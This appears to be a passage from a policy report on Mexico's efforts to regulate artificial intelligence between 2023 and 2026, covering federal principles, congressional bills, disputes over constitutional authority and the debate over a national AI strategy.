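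Officials heard about UNESCO's findings at a forum on AI that the ATDT and the science ministry, Secihti, held in June 2025. The heads of both bodies opened the forum, according to the programme from Secihti (2025), and the ministry presented a national network for AI and high-performance computing. In his talk, *Estado actual de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, Hiram Ponce (2025), vice-president of the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence, cited UNESCO's finding that Mexico had no AI strategy and recommended establishing one, along with an AI authority. He spoke as an academic, so his slides do not show that the government agreed.

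The first general federal statement on AI came in January 2026. Secihti and ATDT's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) sets out ten principles, several of them close to UNESCO's. A person must answer for every decision made with the help of AI, agencies should assess a system's effects before using it, and AI should reflect the country's Indigenous languages. Neither the declaration nor the accompanying statement, Secihti and ATDT's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), mentions UNESCO's assessment or ANIA's Agenda. Such general principles were common in international texts by then, so the similarities do not establish a connection.

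The science minister, Rosaura Ruiz, called the declaration a roadmap for policy, but it includes no timetable, budget or list of responsible bodies. It also leaves out the map, legal review and comparison of institutions that UNESCO had recommended as the first steps. One of its principles is that a decision should not be automated if nobody can explain it, which is stricter than anything in the OECD's text. But adoption is voluntary, and the declaration has no equivalent of the 2018 impact guide's questionnaire, risk levels or quarterly tests.

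## The bills in Congress and the power to pass an AI law

Members of Congress had filed 43 bills on AI by August 2024, and by March 2025 the total since 2020 exceeded 60. Many were narrow. Senator Sanmiguel Sánchez (2025) noted in *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto* that earlier proposals ranged from penalties for making sexual videos to new public bodies that would monitor the technology. At the end of 2025, members still disagreed about whether Congress had the power to pass a general law on AI.

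### The constitutional problem

Article 124 of the Mexican Constitution reserves to the states and Mexico City every power that the constitution does not expressly give to federal officials. Article 73 lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, and AI is not among them. The closest entry is section XVII, which covers information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications, broadband and the internet.

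Óscar Bautista, a Green Party deputy, thought this was enough. In the preamble to a bill published in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the lower house's gazette, he argued that AI runs on servers, networks and digital platforms, so it belongs with the technologies already listed. He also cited a Supreme Court ruling that he said lets Congress legislate on emerging technologies without amending the constitution each time. Such a ruling would greatly help his case, but he gives only part of its reference number. AI also raises questions that have little to do with networks, such as how far a doctor may rely on a program's diagnosis.

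Imelda Sanmiguel, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), argued that an earlier debate had left Congress's power to pass an AI law in doubt, though she did not claim that Congress lacked it. She said an amendment would settle the matter. Without one, a company or a state government could challenge an AI law in court after others had already spent money complying with it.

An ordinary federal law can regulate federal agencies and matters within federal power, such as commerce, but not how a state police force uses facial recognition or how a town council tests software that handles building permits. A general law can do both because it also binds the states and municipalities. But the Supreme Court has held that general laws must originate in a constitutional clause that calls for them. Other parts of Article 73 contain such clauses, for example on government transparency, but Section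 XVII does not. Bautista's argument therefore supports a federal law better than the general law he was proposing.

A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each chamber, and then the approval of a majority of the 32 legislatures of the states and Mexico City. A general law needs only an ordinary majority in both chambers. Anyone who accepted Sanmiguel's argument therefore had to get an amendment approved before Congress could pass a general law.

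### Where bills stop

Most bills never reach a vote. After a legislator files a bill, the chamber sends it to one or more committees. The full chamber normally can't vote until the committees issue a dictamen, a formal report that can recommend approving, changing or rejecting the bill.

Ignacio Loyola, a PAN deputy, filed one of the first bills devoted to AI in the first half of 2023. *Ley para la regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica* (Loyola, 2023) relied on section XVII and Article 6, which guarantees access to information technologies. The bill had 19 articles in three chapters and would have set up a Mexican council to regulate and evaluate the ethical use of AI. In October the lower house's science committee was working on the committee report (dictamen), according to a press summary from the Cámara de Diputados (2023). The bill had not become law when that legislature's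 term ended in August 2024.

Loyola's proposal failed without deputies having to vote against it, and so did later ones. In August 2025, Vocero's *México avanza hacia ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that Congress had begun to study a proposed AI law and that a committee report (*dictamen*) was due before the end of the ordinary session. The autumn session ended in December without Congress passing an AI law.

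### The main proposals

The table lists the main proposals in order. Morena is the party of López Obrador and Sheinbaum, and the PRI is Peña Nieto's.

| Date | Sponsor | Subject | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Ignacio Loyola (PAN) | Ethical regulation of AI and robotics | Ordinary law |
| October 2023 | Jaime Bueno Zertuche (PRI) | A Mexican agency for AI | Ordinary law |
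| November 2023 | Gustavo Madero | Use of AI | Ordinary law |
| 2024 | Ricardo Monreal (Morena) | Regulation of AI | Federal law |
| February 2025 | Imelda Sanmiguel (PAN) | Power to legislate on AI | Amendment |
| February 2025 | Ricardo Monreal (Morena) | Power to legislate on AI | Amendment |
| April 2025 | Gabriela Jiménez and other Morena deputies | "Ethical, sovereign and inclusive" development of AI | Federal law |
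| August 2025 | Eruviel Ávila (Green Party) and 16 deputies from five parties | AI and emerging technologies | Amendment |
| September 2025 | Óscar Bautista (Green Party) | Ethical and technological development of AI | General law |
| December 2025 | Juanita Guerra | Use and control of AI | General law |

#### The agency that was never created

Bueno Zertuche wanted a single agency to coordinate the work of government, universities and scientists, according to Efekto10's *Proponen conformar la Agencia Mexicana para el Desarrollo y Aplicación* (2023). The agency would have had technical and managerial autonomy and a 14-member board chaired by the president of Mexico. The bill would also have required it to draft a national AI strategy, which the executive was not doing.

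Congress never created this agency, though some accounts treat it as real. The opening summary of Flores's article dates the agency's creation to 2023 and describes a national strategy as already mandated. The article itself correctly calls the agency a proposal with several legislative stages still ahead.

#### Regulators, risk and definitions

By 2025 the bills' sponsors wanted regulators with wider powers. El Cronista describes a bill for a National AI Authority that would certify systems, impose sanctions and report each year on new risks. An observatory would look for bias against women and vulnerable groups, and a national fund would pay for development.

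Guerra Mena's bill, *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), would create even more bodies: a national agency, a council, a technology centre and a forum on innovation. It also proposes a National AI Plan. People could object to decisions made by AI systems and receive compensation for unjust harm. Humans would make final decisions, and evaluators could examine a system's algorithms, data and design.

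The bill separates high-risk systems, which can cause "significant harm", from limited-risk systems, which pose no serious danger but can still affect users' lives. These definitions are vague enough that a bank that scores loan applicants could argue its system belongs in either class, since a wrongly refused loan is serious for some families and a nuisance for others. The 2018 impact guide for federal agencies, by contrast, used a questionnaire and a score to decide such cases.

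Guerra called her bill a general law, but its preamble does not explain where Congress would get the power to pass one. The bill's opening articles place duties on the federal administration and private entities, and define "public administration" as the federal one. A law that gives states and municipalities no duties would lose the main advantage of being general. One of the bill's stated aims is to eliminate disinformation that could "defame" technologies using AI. This aim could threaten legitimate criticism of those technologies.

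The sponsors defined AI differently. Madero (2023), in *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, described it as computer systems that try to imitate human thought but cannot tell good from evil. Guerra defined AI as a scientific discipline and defined AI systems separately. Ávila's amendment came closest to the OECD's wording: a machine-based system that turns input into predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. The OECD's version is the easiest to apply because an inspector can check what a program produces but cannot easily establish whether it imitates thought.

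### The amendments of 2025

Senators proposed changing Article 73 as early as October 2023, in an initiative that also covered cybersecurity and "neurorights" (MVS Noticias, *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'*, 2023). Three more proposed amendments followed in 2025.

Sanmiguel's bill was the simplest, adding only the words "artificial intelligence" to section XVII. She hoped this would also clarify which tasks belonged to the federation and which to the states, but adding two words to a list of federal subjects would not divide those tasks, and might even have suggested that the states had no role.

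By then Monreal had moved to the lower house, where he led Morena's deputies. His amendment of 19 February dealt directly with the gap in section XVII by giving Congress 180 days to pass a general law, whereas Sanmiguel's set no deadline.

The amendment of 6 August, printed in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), was much broader. Ávila, who chaired the science committee, and his co-sponsors wanted to change nine articles of the constitution:

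- Articles 1 and 2 would prohibit discrimination arising from AI, with specific protection for Indigenous and Afro-Mexican communities.
- Articles 3 and 4 would bring emerging technologies into school programmes, health care and water management, and protect copyright in works distributed through technology.
- Article 6 would define AI and add it to the services, such as broadband, to which the state guarantees access.
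- Article 21 would allow the authorities to use AI to prevent, investigate and prosecute crimes, provided they respected human rights and did not discriminate.
- Articles 25 and 26 would promote AI in administrative procedures and make science and technology aims of national planning.
- Article 73 would let Congress legislate on the "development and use" of AI.

Congress would then have had a year to adapt the laws, and public bodies would have paid any costs from their existing budgets.

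Putting this much into the constitution had disadvantages. A definition of AI in Article 6 could be corrected only by another amendment, even if the technology changed quickly. A guarantee of access to AI could be expensive, and the text does not specify what people would be entitled to. The provision on policing needed more debate than the addition to Article 73, but legislators who disliked it would have had to reject or rewrite the whole package. Monreal's amendment was better designed for the narrow purpose of giving Congress the power to pass a general law.

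### Why a large majority did not act

Morena and its allies, the Green Party and the Labour Party, held more than two thirds of the lower house and about two thirds of the Senate. They also controlled most state legislatures. The August amendment had signatures from two opposition parties as well, the PRI and Citizens' Movement.

The coalition had shown that it could amend the constitution quickly. An amendment that took effect in December 2024, less than three months into Sheinbaum's term, abolished several autonomous bodies, including INAI and the IFT. INAI closed in March 2025, and a ministry took over its work on data protection. A telecoms law of July 2025 replaced the IFT with a commission attached to the new digital agency, the ATDT, and the IFT closed that October.

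So a shortage of votes does not explain why the AI amendments stalled. President López Obrador had proposed abolishing the regulators, and Sheinbaum supported the proposal. The AI amendments came from individual legislators, and even Monreal, who led the largest group in the lower house, did not get his passed.

The coalition also had no agreed plan. Jiménez and her Morena colleagues filed a bill for a federal law in April 2025 (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2025), two months after their leader had proposed an amendment that would lead to a general law. In August, Jiménez signed Ávila's amendment. Six weeks later Bautista, from Ávila's party, filed a bill for a general law, arguing that no amendment was necessary. Each sponsor had a proposal to announce, but there was no official version for the others to support.

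The executive was busy reorganising itself. The ATDT, which took over federal digital policy, and Secihti, the science ministry that replaced the former science council, both began work in January 2025. In the National Development Plan for 2025–2030, the government promised to make Mexico a scientific and technological power and called for technological autonomy and digital sovereignty. It also addressed AI in a bill on industrial property, which covers patents and trade marks. But it had not settled on a general AI law that its majority could pass. At the two bodies' forum in June 2025, the science minister, Rosaura Ruiz, was still calling for a discussion of how to build rules on AI.

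Abolishing the regulators made such a law harder to design. It removed the independent IFT, one of UNESCO's options for an AI authority. Any other authority would have to be a new autonomous body, which went against the government's reform, or part of the executive. An authority within the executive would have to regulate other federal agencies' AI systems while answering to the same president as those agencies.

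### The Senate committee and the plan for 2026

The Senate set up a committee, led by PRI senator Rolando Zapata Bello, to analyze, monitor and evaluate how Mexico applies and develops AI. According to Vocero, Zapata Bello told a seminar that the committee was preparing a basic law to promote and regulate AI and, separately, a national plan or strategy. The strategy would be an executive document involving government, companies and other institutions.

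*Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Congress was aiming to pass a general law before the end of the year. Zapata Bello wanted a flexible law based on principles, with stricter treatment for risky systems and self-regulation for others. The constitutional problem remained, and in August Jiménez had proposed another amendment to Article 73, acknowledging in its preamble that AI bills had been accumulating without success since 2023. President Sheinbaum had meanwhile begun to press for action, and La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that a party group would support her call for progress once a constitutional reform had passed.

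In October, legislators and specialists were still discussing what the law should cover, according to HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026). On 24 November, the Mexican Academy of Communication announced that it had made 58 proposals on a Senate bill and joined talks on another bill, which the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing, according to Quadratín Querétaro's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). News coverage up to then showed no dictamen or vote, and about three weeks of the session remained to meet the target.

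### Whether a law should come before a strategy

The main argument for a general law is that the states are already passing their own AI laws. *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (El Imparcial, 2026) reports that by August 2026 state legislatures had received about 200 bills on AI and approved 39, but only two states had defined AI. In the amendment, Jiménez warned of 32 parallel regimes, according to Navarrete Lezama's *Proponen facultar a Congreso para legislar en materia de IA* (2026). Jiménez added that the Supreme Court had remarked on the lack of a federal framework when reviewing a state law.

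The case for a general law is stronger for AI systems used across the country than for deepfakes, which two states can punish differently without much trouble for anyone else. A company that sells one hiring tool in ten states could face ten definitions of AI, and a rejected applicant's rights could depend on where the employer is. A general law could set a common minimum. Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, supported this route but wanted Congress to consider the constitution carefully, given how far AI can affect fundamental rights.

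Salma Jalife, who had run the 2019 consultation on AI and now headed Centro México Digital, objected that Mexico had not decided what role it wanted to play in AI. At the September debate she said the country lacked the investment, infrastructure and capacity to develop its own systems, and she questioned writing rules before understanding the models and algorithms they would cover. Her colleague Alberto Farca wanted separate strategies for health, education and industry, and better use of public data. Jiménez's own figures partly support Jalife. AI-related exports rose from 1.5% of GDP in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025, but the preamble links this rise to computing equipment and electronics, which Mexico can assemble without developing any AI of its own.

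UNESCO's advice partly supports both sides. Its assessment put a study of the AI ecosystem first, which is close to what Jalife was asking for, and then put the legal framework before the strategy, as Zapata Bello proposed. López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, wanted the law itself to encourage innovation without making the country dependent on foreign technology, though achieving that takes money and a plan as well as a law.

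Zapata Bello proposed that the law require the Mexican state to issue a national AI strategy. This would correct a weakness of the 2018 strategy, which the next government could drop without breaking any law. It would not guarantee a good strategy, because a government could comply by issuing a short document with no budget.

Hugo Luna, a deputy at the same debate, preferred a brief general law that would serve as a "flight plan", with the details left to reforms in areas such as health, education, finance and intellectual property. Congress could probably agree on a brief law sooner, but most of the duties would then depend on later bills, each of which would need its own dictamen.
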